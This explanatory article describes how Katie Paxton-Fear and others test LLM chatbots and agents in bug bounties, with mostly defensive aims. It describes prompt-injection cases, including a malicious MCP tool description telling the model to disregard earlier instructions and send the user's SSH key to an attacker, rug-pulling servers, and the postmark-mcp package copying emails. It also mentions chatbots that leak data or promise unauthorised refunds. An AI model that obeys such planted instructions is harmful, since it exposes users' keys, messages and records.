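# Katie Paxton-Fear on testing LLM applications for bug bounties

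## Who Katie Paxton-Fear is and what an LLM application contains

Katie Paxton-Fear is a British educator and ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws with the owner's permission. She publishes videos under the name InsiderPhD and teaches beginners to find flaws in web applications and in APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. More recently she has applied the same method to products built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that generates replies to the text it receives. These products, called LLM applications, also contain ordinary software such as web pages, APIs, databases and user accounts, and her approach is to test these parts as well as the model. Much of this testing takes place in bug bounty programs, in which organisations offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws within published rules.

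### Career and present post

Paxton-Fear came to security from data science. "I was an AI person, applying that to cyber," she told Cybersecurity Magazine. She took a computer science degree at Salford and a PhD in Defence and Security at Cranfield, according to *Dr Katie Paxton-Fear*, a staff profile from when she lectured at Manchester Metropolitan University. Her doctoral research applied natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language, to insider threat, the harm that an organisation's own people can do to it. In a 2020 conference paper, she, Hodges and Buckley automatically mapped written accounts of insider attacks onto existing frameworks for describing them.

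Paxton-Fear began hacking midway through her PhD, when friends talked her into attending a London event run by HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounty programs for other organisations. She had never used Burp, a standard tool for inspecting traffic between a browser and a server, but she found two valid flaws in Uber's apps. At a second event, in Las Vegas, she found two more, in Yahoo. She has since reported flaws to organisations including Verizon and the US Department of Defense. She told The Daily Swig that she started her YouTube channel because courses either showed people how to install Burp or celebrated six-figure discoveries, with little for someone trying to find a first bug. The channel had nearly 16,000 subscribers at the time, and about 100,000 by July 2026, according to Semgrep (2026).

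Her first security employer outside the university was Traceable, which sells API security products. Black Hat's *Katie Paxton-Fear* (2024) lists her there as technical marketing manager and API hacker, and SecureWorld's *About the Speaker* lists a later title, Principal Security Research Engineer. By August 2025 she was Staff Security Advocate at Semgrep, which makes tools that scan source code for flaws. Semgrep still described her as a security advocate in July 2026. Some conference biographies are well out of date. For example, YOW!'s *Katie Paxton-Fear* has the tagline "PhD Student" above a paragraph about her doctorate.

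Both jobs affect how much weight to give her public statements on AI. In GOTO's *Katie Paxton-Fear*, a first-person biography, she calls herself "a key technical partner for our sales and marketing team" and adds that she aims to give vendor-neutral advice. That may well be true, but much of her material on AI applications first appeared as publicity for a company that sells in that area.

### The public record on AI applications

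She was already interested in AI systems as targets during her PhD. In the Daily Swig interview from that time, she said she worried less about attackers using AI than about the AI systems companies had already deployed without letting anyone test them on platforms like HackerOne. She wanted data scientists and machine learning engineers to become hackers. She also predicted that AI would not replace bug hunting, because it would need a great deal of data from bug hunters, who would not hand it over. That reasoning looks weaker now, partly because of later work published under her name (see the June 2026 entry below).

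Little of what she has taught about AI since then exists as text. In order, the record runs:

- May 2023: travisintigriti (2023), in *Bug Bytes #199*, posted an issue of a bug bounty newsletter that Paxton-Fear curated. "Hacking LLMs" led the title, and the issue pointed readers to HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition.
- August 2023, or possibly 2024: the webinar Traceable's *Generative AI & APIs* (2023), with Paxton-Fear as the speaker. The abstract is open to all, and the recording sits behind a registration form.
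- 2024: the talk "I'm an API Hacker", in which, by its full title, she explains how she hacks targets "from the Military to AI". Her biography counts this among the top-voted sessions at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, without giving the year. Kong, a company that sells API software, hosts a video of the talk from its own API Summit in 2024. The only text with it is an abstract about four bug bounty finds, in which AI does not come up.
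- 19 August 2025: the webinar Semgrep's *MCP* (2025), with Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison, on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which an LLM application finds and calls external tools. Abstract only.
- 8 September 2025: Paxton-Fear, in *MCP*, wrote up that webinar for Semgrep's blog. This one is public in full, though it presents her views and Dennison's together, so a given sentence could have started with either of them.
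- 2025: Paxton-Fear (2025), in *AI Agents Gone Rogue?*, spoke at the YOW! developer conferences in Melbourne, Brisbane and Sydney about how people build, defend and attack AI-enabled apps. A 31-minute recording exists, but the field marked "Transcript" merely repeats the abstract.
- 16 December 2025: Semgrep's *Security Rulez* (2025), a live debate with Aubrey King of the company F5 that took in the question of whether AI actually helps security teams. Abstract only.
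- March 2026: Semgrep's *No AI Without APIs* (2026), a webinar on API hacking in the AI era, and then a run of San Francisco sessions that Semgrep (2026) lists. Among them were an open discussion for AI sceptics at the BSidesSF conference and an RSA talk on repairing "vibe coded" apps, which people create by describing what they want to an AI tool. All of these are public as abstracts.
- 22 June 2026: Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), a benchmark of AI models at finding access control flaws in source code. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, names Paxton-Fear and three colleagues as its authors. It is public in full. The best set-up, a commercial model inside Semgrep's own pipeline, reached 61% on F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed flaws. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model with nothing but a prompt and the code, reached 39%.

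Another source, *The Security Blind Spots of Vibe Coding*, is a newsletter account by the publisher Packt of her workshop "Hack Before You Launch". It reports her argument in some detail, mostly in paraphrase.

The date of the Traceable webinar is uncertain. Its page gives 13 August 2023, a Sunday, which is an odd day for a business webinar. In a May 2024 press release from the RSA Conference, Traceable (2024) was still telling readers to "claim your spot". The company may have been offering a recording to new registrants, or the date on the page may be wrong. The date matters a little for credit, because the webinar's abstract contains the line "AI security starts at the API", and *To Secure Generative AI Applications, Start with Your APIs* (Marie, 2024), which Traceable published in March 2024, makes the same argument in its title. If the webinar came second, Paxton-Fear was presenting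 a company position that a colleague had already published.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty program starts with its scope, which lists the systems people may test and the kinds of flaw they may report. For example, an airline might open its booking site and API to testers, exclude the outside firm that handles card payments, and forbid anything that slows the site down. A tester then commonly signs up for two accounts to try to reach one from the other without touching a stranger's data. If she finds a flaw, she writes a report with the affected address, the exact steps to reproduce it, and what an attacker could gain from it.

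Staff at the organisation or at a platform such as HackerOne then triage the report, which means checking whether it is valid, new and serious. They repeat the tester's steps, search for earlier reports of the same flaw and set a severity. Programs generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and the amount depends largely on the severity. Developers then fix the problem, and the tester may get permission to publish an account of it. Governments run bug bounties too. Katie Moussouris led the launch of the first US government bug bounty, "Hack the Pentagon", according to SANS's *SEC595*. She also co-wrote the ISO standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities.

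A bug's severity depends more on its consequences than on how clever it is technically. In the Daily Swig interview, Paxton-Fear gives the example of a flaw that let her lengthen or shorten an airport runway, presumably in the data of some aviation system. The flaw was technically simple but could have killed people, because a large jet needs a certain distance to stop. People who aren't programmers can report bugs too. She told Cybersecurity Magazine a story from HackerOne about an Uber driver who found that driving very slowly down a street could trigger surge pricing. Uber's support staff told him it was a security issue and sent him to the bug bounty program.

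Triage is now under strain. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their HackerOne program in January 2026 because of a wave of AI-written reports. At one point seven arrived within sixteen hours, and none was valid. At the DEF CON hacker conference that August, Paxton-Fear and her Semgrep colleague Max vonBlankenburg were due to present a quick filter for such reports. The triager tries to turn the report's description into a static analysis rule, a pattern that a scanner can search for in source code. The rule should find something if the flaw is real and well specified, but not if it is invented. The idea suits an open-source project like curl. It looks less safe for flaws that consist of a missing check, because, as Paxton-Fear and her co-authors wrote in the June benchmark, static analysis then has no dangerous function to flag. A triager who relied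 on the filter alone could reject a genuine report.

### One message through a chatbot

Paxton-Fear says she hacks by asking herself, "If I was a developer, how would I have messed this up?" She told Cybersecurity Magazine that when she looks at an airline booking site, she pictures the database behind it, with its lists of flights and passengers, and wonders whether she can get the passenger list. The same exercise works for a chatbot. Suppose the airline adds one, and a logged-in passenger asks when her flight leaves.

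1. The browser sends the question to the airline's API. With it go a session token, which identifies her account, and usually a number that identifies the conversation.
2. The application checks the token, loads the earlier messages and assembles one long text for the model. At the top stands the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions (discuss only travel, keep answers short). The conversation and the new question follow.
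3. The application passes this text to the model through a second API. Most organisations rent a model from an outside supplier, and some host their own, according to Traceable's *Discover and Protect Generative AI APIs*.
4. The model processes the text. LLMs are at bottom "next-token predictors", as Thacker (2025), in *How to hack AI apps*, puts it, which means that they extend a text one small piece at a time, though Thacker adds that the phrase undersells what they can now do. Since the flight time is nowhere in the text, the model's output is a structured request for a lookup, with the name of a function and a booking reference.
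5. Ordinary code receives that request, queries the bookings database and adds the result to the text. The model never touches the database itself. The developer has chosen whose permissions the query runs with: the passenger's own, or those of a service account that can read every booking.
6. The model produces an answer from the longer text, the API returns it, and the browser displays it.

The simplest LLM application has fewer parts than this. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk from NVIDIA's AI security team, Lynch (2025) shows it as a user, a front end and an inference service, the server that runs the model. Lynch counts an application as an agent once the model's output feeds into further requests to the model, or the AI acts with authority delegated by the user. By that definition, the flight lookup makes the airline's chatbot a simple agent. The passenger doesn't see the machinery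 behind the chatbot, and now the builder may not either. According to Packt's account of the workshop, Paxton-Fear calls the unseen APIs, libraries and cloud services "invisible glue", which an AI coding tool can assemble for someone who never learns that it is there.

Three kinds of attack enter this path at different points. Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the chat window (direct injection) or place it in content that the model processes on someone else's behalf (indirect injection). For instance, a passenger could write instructions into the "special requests" field of a booking, which the model would process when an airline employee asks a chatbot for a summary. Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, adds uploaded documents, web pages and logs as possible carriers. Prompt injection is possible because the system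 prompt, the passenger's question and the booking record reach the model as one text. Database programmers have long used parameterised queries to keep data apart from commands, but with an LLM, according to Semgrep's *MCP* (2025), "it's all just one big string". Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this is a learned tendency that an attacker can sometimes overcome. ReversingLabs reports that prompt injection still ranks first in the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, an industry list of security risks.

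A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained or told it to refuse. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI models, gives recipes for methamphetamine and sarin as examples of such output. If the airline's chatbot wrote out one of these recipes, the airline would be embarrassed, but no passenger's booking would have leaked. Usage of the term varies. Course notes from LMU classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, and 0DIN's examples of jailbreaks include the exposure of sensitive data. It helps bounty hunters to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, because a jailbreak can succeed against a model that has no access to anything.

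Broken access control is a flaw that lets users see data or take actions that their account should not permit, and it can occur in software without an LLM. The most common form is insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The June 2026 Semgrep post shows an example in a few lines of code, which take a user number from a web address and return that user's record without checking who made the request. Anyone with a login can change the number and read somebody else's data. According to the post, IDOR is fourth on HackerOne's list of vulnerability types. In the airline's chatbot, the obvious thing to test is the conversation number that the browser sends with each message. If the API returns any conversation to any account, a tester can read strangers' chats by changing that number, without needing a clever prompt.

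The categories overlap at the lookup. Suppose a passenger tells the chatbot that she is an airline supervisor and asks for the details of someone else's booking. The model may well produce the lookup request, and if the query runs under the service account, which can read every booking, the reply will include the other passenger's details. A prompt triggered the leak, so a developer could respond with a stricter system prompt, which the next attacker would try to get around. Or the developer could run the query with the passenger's own permissions, so that the same prompt retrieves nothing even if the model still requests the lookup.

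## Testing the APIs, data access and permissions around a chatbot

Paxton-Fear's central claim about LLM applications is that their security starts at the API. The wording comes from the abstract for Traceable's *Generative AI & APIs* (2023), which the company may have written for her. She argues that developers use APIs when they want a reliable way to call somebody else's code, and that they did the same with language models. People who already test APIs can therefore apply their existing skills, tools and processes to generative AI.

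The abstract mentions three ways to connect a model. A company can rent one through a third party's API, such as OpenAI's. It can run an open model on its own machines with a tool such as Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, which takes requests through an API. Or it can build its own system and add an API wrapper, a layer of code that gives other programs a simple way to use it.

The targets differ somewhat from case to case, though the abstract doesn't say what to test in each. With a rented model, the supplier looks after its own API, so the tester examines the company's code in front of it and the secret key the company uses to call the model. Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter and former AI engineer, says chatbots often expose such keys in the web page's source. With a deployment tool, the obvious test is whether an outsider can skip the company's login by reaching the model server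 directly. A home-made wrapper may have had no outside testing, so the tester checks whether it identifies its callers and limits what each one can request.

### The testing sequence

Paxton-Fear doesn't seem to have published a written procedure for testing chatbots. Her API routine covers the middle steps of such a procedure, and other practitioners supply most of the steps that involve the model.

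The tester begins by mapping what the chatbot can read and do. In Infosec's *How to hack an API* (2025), a podcast episode with a live demonstration, Paxton-Fear tells beginners to pick an application they already use and match each of its features to the API requests behind it. For chatbots, Thacker also checks which websites, emails, images or documents reach the model, and whether the tester's own account can change any of them. He then looks for ways that data could leave, such as links and images in the chatbot's replies or emails that it can send. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the text given to the model. If a company has put internal documents in the store behind a public chatbot, a customer may get them by asking.

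The map should include actions as well as data. Paxton-Fear teaches that an API usually lets people create, read, update and delete each kind of record, and that each operation can go wrong separately. Ads Dawson, an AI security researcher, uses the same four operations in *Introduction to hacking LLM applications to steal crown jewels shiny rocks*, written for Bugcrowd. Dawson argues that everyday application flaws become much more valuable to an attacker once a model has tools that can reach them.

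Sometimes a tester can simply ask the chatbot what it does. *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes a test for the security company Synack in which a login page accepted any username and led to a chatbot. Pandya asked what it was for, with no attack in mind, and it replied that it could look up employee data and run database queries. It then correctly retrieved records on request. Pandya took ten rows from a table of people as proof and earned a reward, and later found that the same route could be used to read files on the server. A chatbot can misdescribe its abilities, so testers need evidence such as those ten rows to confirm its answer. The login that checked nothing and the database account with far too much access were the underlying faults here, and both are ordinary ones.

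Next, the tester watches the requests that the application makes, which Paxton-Fear does with Burp. In the Infosec demonstration, she fills in one registration form and one login form, and Burp shows quite a lot more activity than that. She warns that a real site may send 300 requests, most of them for adverts and tracking.

With a chatbot, unlike in her shopping example, some of the API requests may not appear in Burp. Burp will show the customer's message going out, but if the application looks up an order on the company's own servers, that request never passes through the browser. The tester can open the ordinary order page or the mobile app and record the requests there, because the chatbot may well use the same API, though the tester can't be sure of that from outside.

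The third step, testing those APIs directly, is most clearly Paxton-Fear's own. As InsiderPhD, in *Finding Your First Bug*, she tells viewers to click every button, guess at further endpoints (addresses within an API that each do one job) and copy them all into a spreadsheet. They then repeat each request, first without cookies (small pieces of data that identify the logged-in user to the server) and then with the cookies of an account that has fewer permissions. If a request that should now fail still works, they have probably found a flaw. She also tries older versions of the API, because a bug that developers fixed in version 3 may still exist in version 1.

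Her Infosec demonstration on OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice site, shows why she tests every endpoint. She changes her basket number from 6 to 1 and sees another user's basket. When she makes the same change to an address number, she gets an error about malicious activity. At the checkout she changes the number that identifies her payment card, and the order goes through on somebody else's card. She therefore can't assume that because one endpoint blocks the change, the next one will too. She says that about 90 percent of her hacking looks like this, and that she has found such flaws in the US military, social media platforms and "AI products". She doesn't name the AI products, so nobody can check those examples, but this is her most direct public statement that the method also works on AI products.

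The identifier can be a name or key instead of a number, according to the definition of the flaw in *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Changing an identifier from 6 to 1 is harmless in a practice shop, but on a live site record 1 may belong to a real customer. El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock avoid this in *403 Forbidden?* by using the usual two accounts and swapping identifiers only between them. Their rule for an online order is roughly that user *u* may cancel order *o* only if creator(*o*) = *u*. To test it, the tester places an order from account A, logs in as account B and requests A's order. She should read the whole response, because some servers don't report a refusal in the status code. Long random identifiers make a flaw harder to exploit, but they don't replace the permission check, since people leak identifiers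 in screenshots, support forums and web archives. A tester who owns both accounts already knows both identifiers, so she doesn't have to guess them.

After testing the API, she tests whether the model can reach the same data or actions. This step comes from Thacker, who says a tester can sometimes persuade the model to return other people's data if the AI application doesn't share the user's authorization. From account B, she asks the chatbot for the record that the API just refused to give that account. Because the output varies, she may need several attempts, and Thacker advises including screenshots and video in the report. A refusal by the chatbot is weaker evidence that the record is protected than a refusal by the API, because the application may already have fetched the record and added it to the model's input, where a differently worded question might reveal it.

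### How often testers find broken access control

Paxton-Fear apparently finds broken access control in every API she tests. Tanya Janca teaches secure coding and belongs to the team behind OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, which is separate from its list for LLM applications. In the April 2026 Talk Python To Me episode *OWASP Top 10 (2025 List) for Python Devs*, Janca recalled Paxton-Fear saying, "I have never not once found broken access control in an API." The podcast's list of quotations adds commas that reverse the meaning, but the summary on the same page has it right.

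The remark is second-hand and describes one hunter's experience. It isn't based on a count of APIs, and a bounty hunter can choose targets that look weak.

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues did measure a rate, and it is much lower. On 100 live web applications, their automated tool found 584 endpoints where access control might matter. Nineteen of these, about 3 percent, had exploitable flaws, spread over seven sites. The two results are closer than they look, because the tool looked for one pattern and avoided anything that might touch a stranger's data, while a person can spend days on a single application and try many kinds of mistake. Seven in 100 is probably best read as the share of sites where a careful automated check finds an exploitable flaw. The study wasn't about chatbots, so neither figure gives a rate for LLM applications.

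Broken access control ranks first on OWASP's 2025 list for web applications, but Janca points out that much of the data comes from companies reporting what their automated tools can find, so the ranking doesn't settle the question either.

### An illustration: the support bot and the wrong order

Suppose a tester has two accounts at an online shop. She used account A to order a kettle with an unusual gift note, and account B to order a lamp. She logs in as B and gives the support bot A's order number, and it replies with the details of an order that isn't B's. Four different faults could cause this.

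*The model invented the order.* The tester compares the reply with the order page in account A. If the kettle and the gift note appear in the reply, and she has never mentioned them in B's chats, the data is almost certainly real. If they don't, she can't tell whether the model made the order up or returned a third customer's order, so the shop has to compare the reply with its own records. The shop can fix invented orders by displaying order details directly from the database result and returning a plain "order not found" when there is no result. An invented order doesn't leak anyone's data, but that doesn't settle whether a bounty program would pay for the report.

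A report to OpenAI shows how hard this can be without planted data. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) reported that ChatGPT had produced what looked like another person's medical information during ordinary use. The reviewers closed the report as not reproducible. After an internal review confirmed an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions", they reopened it, rated it P1, the most serious level, and paid $2,000. Uzonyi's abstract says the data was confirmed as authentic, but according to the write-up's chronology, OpenAI did not confirm that. Uzonyi argues that reviewers should check such reports against real records before closing them, especially when the details are specific and consistent. Specific details are weak evidence, since language models invent them easily, but the check seems worth making because only the company can do it.

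*The API fails to check ownership.* If the order is real, the tester logs in as B and requests A's order directly from the shop's API. If the API returns it, the flaw exists with or without the bot. Every endpoint that accepts an order number needs to check that the logged-in user owns that order. A stricter system prompt wouldn't help, because an attacker can bypass the bot.

*The bot uses an over-privileged service account.* In this case, the API refuses B's direct request, but the bot still returns the order. To test for this, the tester starts a new conversation and gives only the order number, without claiming to be anybody. If the bot returns the order, its lookup probably runs under such an account, which the shop can confirm from its logs. As with the airline's chatbot, the fix is to run the lookup with the customer's own permissions. Thacker lists shared authorization as one of the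 few guaranteed improvements, while most of the other defences on the list only reduce the risk.

*The bot passes on an identity that the user typed.* In this version, the bot returns nothing when the tester gives only the order number, but returns the order once the tester adds account A's email address. The model fills in the lookup's customer field from the conversation. Developers should take that field out of the model's control and have the server fill it in from the login session.

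The last two faults often go together. A typed email address works only because the lookup's credentials can read that customer's orders, so running the lookup with B's permissions would fix both. Removing the email field would fix this lookup, but the service account would keep its powerful access, which a later feature could expose. A broken API can also hide either fault, so the tester should repeat the bot test after the developers repair the ownership check.

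### Failures that API checks don't explain

Some chatbot failures involve no missing access check. Thacker lists a carmaker's chatbot that agrees to sell a truck for one dollar and an airline's chatbot that tells a customer he is due a refund. Both customers were allowed to use the chat, and neither bad answer depended on anyone else's data.

Training data is a harder case for Paxton-Fear's claim. According to Dawson, a model trained or fine-tuned on confidential material can reproduce parts of it if given the right prompts. If the shop had fine-tuned its bot on old support tickets, the model itself could output a customer's address. The application would have no chance to check permissions because it would make no database request.

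Indirect prompt injection can also get past a correct permission check. In one of Thacker's examples, an attacker plants instructions in a record, much like the note in the airline's "special requests" field. When a user asks the AI to use that record, the AI acts in that user's session, and the API allows the action because the user has permission to perform it. This is difficult to prevent because models mix instructions and data in a single text, and Thacker says there is currently no complete fix. Course notes from LMU accordingly treat both the model and the application around it as parts of the attack surface.

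One can reply on Paxton-Fear's behalf that ordinary access checks hold whatever the model outputs. A model may resist a manipulative prompt 99 times and fail on the next attempt, but a correct ownership check always refuses B's request for A's order. A successful injection can therefore reach only what the current user could already reach. That may include everything in the user's mailbox, but not other people's mailboxes. Checks can also limit what the bot does. De Block's podcast notes in *Exploring AI, APIs, and the Social Engineering of LLMs* link successful prompt injections to business logic flaws and missing checks, and mention a customer service bot that issues an unauthorised refund. If the refund API checks eligibility itself, the bot can't send money to an ineligible customer, even if it has promised to.

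Beginning with the API is also practical because a shop that rents its model can repair an ownership check itself but can't retrain the model. In Thacker's division of responsibilities, the application's developers own its login, permissions and tool security, while the model's supplier shares the work of making the model more robust. Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, written after the Black Hat conference in 2026, also raises the concern that many current defences concentrate on the model.

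Veracode sells application security, however, and so did both of Paxton-Fear's employers, Traceable and Semgrep. Traceable's March 2024 post on securing generative AI ends with a pitch for its API security platform. Semgrep (2026) promotes a code scanner for companies whose AI tools write code that no human reviews. Paxton-Fear was working for Traceable when she explained, in Infosec's *Becoming an API security and bug bounty pro*, her interest in what she calls "eat your vegetables", the worry that people caught up in AI hype neglect basic security. At Semgrep she works directly with customers, according to her speaker biography for the 4YFN event.

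The testing advice doesn't depend on either company's product. In the Infosec walkthrough, Paxton-Fear says that she uses the free version of Burp and that beginners shouldn't spend money until they have earned some from hacking. Anyone with two accounts and a bug bounty program's permission can check whether the method works on a given application.

Traceable's post makes the stronger claim that monitoring at the API layer is a way to mitigate prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure and unsafe handling of the model's output. A monitor there has access to the text going in and out, but to stop an injection it must also determine whether a piece of ordinary language is an attack. Thacker rates simple text filters among the least effective defences because an attacker can reword the prompt. Ownership checks don't require that judgement, so evidence that they work isn't evidence that a monitoring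 product can stop prompt injection.

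## Testing AI agents that use external tools

An attacker can do more damage by manipulating an AI agent that can send email, edit files or spend money than a support bot that only looks up orders, though the bot can still leak data. Paxton-Fear's fullest text on agents is the September 2025 Semgrep post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which summarises her webinar with Drew Dennison. According to the post, they compare MCP to USB-C because any compatible model can connect to any compatible tool. Their examples include creating a ticket in a project tracker and editing files on a developer's computer.

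### How a tool call works

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it has since become the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to the server. Paxton-Fear uses the example of a to-do list app in Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), a later post. With such an app, a call would run roughly like this:

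1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameters, such as "add item" with a text and a deadline.
2. The client puts the descriptions into the model's context, the text that the model processes, together with the system prompt and the user's message.
3. The user asks for a reminder to renew her passport by Friday. The model picks "add item" and outputs a structured request with the text and the date.
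4. The client sends the request to the server. Many clients first ask the user to click "allow".
5. Ordinary code on the server adds the item, with whatever file access, network access and API keys the server has. The result goes back into the context, and the model may then pick another tool.

Paxton-Fear points out that tools work much like API endpoints. A developer can leave sensitive functions, such as account settings, off the list of tools available to the agent.

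Paxton-Fear's colleague Kurt Boberg wrote Semgrep's separate testing guide, *A Security Engineer's Guide to MCP*, which tells testers to treat an MCP server like any other API. He starts with MCP Inspector, a tool that connects directly to a server and lists what it offers, so the tester doesn't have to ask the model. The Inspector had a serious flaw that let attackers run code through crafted messages. Its developers fixed this in version 0.14.1, so testers should check their version first.

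### Hidden instructions in a tool description

In the first failure that Paxton-Fear and Dennison describe, a malicious server poses as a simple weather tool. The tool's description includes an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, read the user's private SSH key (a file that can give access to other computers) and send it to the attacker. The client puts the whole description into the context at step 2, so the model may follow the instruction even if the user never asks about the weather.

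They compare connecting to an untrusted server with installing a malicious code editor extension. The comparison fits a server that runs on the user's own machine, but such a server may not need a hidden instruction, because its code can often read the key itself. Hidden instructions are more useful to an attacker whose server runs elsewhere, or who wants data that only another server can reach. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration of the second case, in which researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's messages. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use.

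Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to MCP* (2025) calls it "rug-pulling" when a server changes its tool descriptions after a user approves it. A tester can save the full tool list, search it for invisible characters and compare it with later copies to catch changes. To test the client, she can run her own server with a harmless instruction in a tool description, such as to open a marker file she has created, and check whether the client opens the file.

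### A trusted server that accepts an unsafe path

The second failure comes from careless code rather than a malicious server. A company builds an MCP server that is meant to let a model read only the files in one project folder. A user asks for a file whose path leads outside that folder, to the computer's list of user accounts. The model passes the path to the server, which opens the file without checking that it is in the project folder. Web developers knew about this flaw, called path traversal, long before LLMs.

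This flaw matters less when someone runs the server on her own laptop, because she can usually open the file anyway. It becomes serious if the server runs on a company machine, or if the path comes from instructions that an attacker has planted in a document.

The server should work out the path's full location, then check that that location is inside the permitted folder. A tester can test this by calling the tool without going through the model and giving it a path to a marker file outside the folder.

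Professional developers make this mistake too. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects 24 MCP flaws publicly disclosed up to February 2026, five of which were path traversal. One was in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version control system. Until a fix in December 2025, the server failed to keep requests inside the configured repository. In 18 of the 24 cases, the software didn't properly check its input. The sample is small and includes only reported flaws, so it can't show how common they are across all servers, but it does suggest that a tester with ordinary API skills has plenty to find.

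### Why a prompt can't work like a database query

Paxton-Fear and Dennison trace the problem to mixing data with commands. With a parameterised query, a developer gives the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the user's text separately. If somebody enters a database command in a name field, the database treats it as a name. A prompt has no equivalent gap, so the model has to infer which parts of the text to follow.

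This argument comes right after the path example, but it fits the weather tool better. When the model requests a file, the server receives the path in a separate field, and ordinary code can reject an unsafe path every time. Developers can therefore fix the path flaw completely. They have no equally reliable way to make a model treat a tool description purely as information, and the model needs the description to use the tool.

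David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). He argues that comparing the two is dangerous because SQL injection, the database version of the attack, has a proper fix and prompt injection may never have one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone less privileged can trick into using its privileges for them. He advises using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He likes the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent summarising a stranger's email would then be unable to use any tool that the stranger couldn't.

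The research from 2026 mostly supports this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component and calls separating instructions from data an open problem. It adds that separation wouldn't be enough, because false data can still end up in a tool's arguments even when the model follows no planted instruction. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) discusses research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge the source of a passage partly by its style. When they rewrote attack text to look less like the format the model expected, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

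Attacks have nevertheless become much harder. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned an evaluation of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a second model reviews each action before it runs. None of the 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that worked about 80 percent of the time. In the attack, Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. One reader objected that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, since the model never followed planted instructions, and Willison agreed. The two results are therefore compatible, but Rehberger's attack still runs an attacker's code on the user's machine.

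A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that a model separates data from commands. According to *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a model can avoid an attack by ignoring the suspicious text, even when its task is to process that text. A tester should therefore check whether the agent still did the job. If she asks it to translate an email that contains a planted instruction, the agent should translate the instruction without carrying it out.

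### The postmark-mcp package

Three weeks after the MCP post, Paxton-Fear wrote about a real case. Companies use Postmark to send email such as password resets and receipts. Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, published an MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email that went through the server.

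The malicious version of the package dates from 17 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company Koi reported the package on 25 September, and Paxton-Fear's post followed on 2 October. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm, which didn't remove copies that people had already installed.

Koi's estimate of the damage is rough, and the company says it can only "guestimate" the impact. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 percent were in active use, counted each of those as one organisation, and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 downloads in total, so the weekly figure probably describes the package's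 only busy week.

Both Koi and Paxton-Fear emphasise that the developer released 15 clean versions before the malicious one. ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September, which would mean that all 15 came out within about two days. That would be a short record of good behaviour, although Koi writes of tools that stay legitimate for months. Anyone who vets a package should check the release dates as well as the number of versions.

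Paxton-Fear concludes that MCP is "simple by design" rather than insecure by design, because it leaves identity and permissions to the application behind the server. Koi argues that MCP has no security model at all. Their views are closer than they sound, since Paxton-Fear also writes that the only controls were the user's choice to run a server and possibly an API key. Koi sells a product that screens packages like this one, so it has a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

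### Her defences, and what they would have stopped

Paxton-Fear and Dennison recommend three protections. The first is a list of approved servers, limited to official, vetted or internally built ones. The second is to run each server with few privileges and isolated from the rest of the computer, for instance in a container. The third is a "context firewall" such as MCP Context Protector from the security company Trail of Bits. It records a tool's description on first use and guards against later changes, a technique called pinning.

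Pinning would help against the WhatsApp attack, where the description changed after installation. It would do little against a description that was malicious from the start, and nothing against postmark-mcp, where the attacker changed the code and didn't need to change the description. Isolation wouldn't have stopped the copied emails either, because the server needed permission to send email and the extra line used that same permission. An approved list would have worked if whoever approved the package had checked that it came from Postmark. Paxton-Fear writes in her post that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack. A tester could also have caught it by sending an email through the agent and inspecting what the server sent to Postmark.

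Isolation is most useful when a check fails. In an early version of its own MCP server, Semgrep found a path flaw that would have let someone run scans on any file. According to Boberg, the damage was limited because the server ran in a container under an account with minimal permissions. Rehberger also recommends isolating coding agents, restricting their network access, and keeping SSH keys where they can't reach them.

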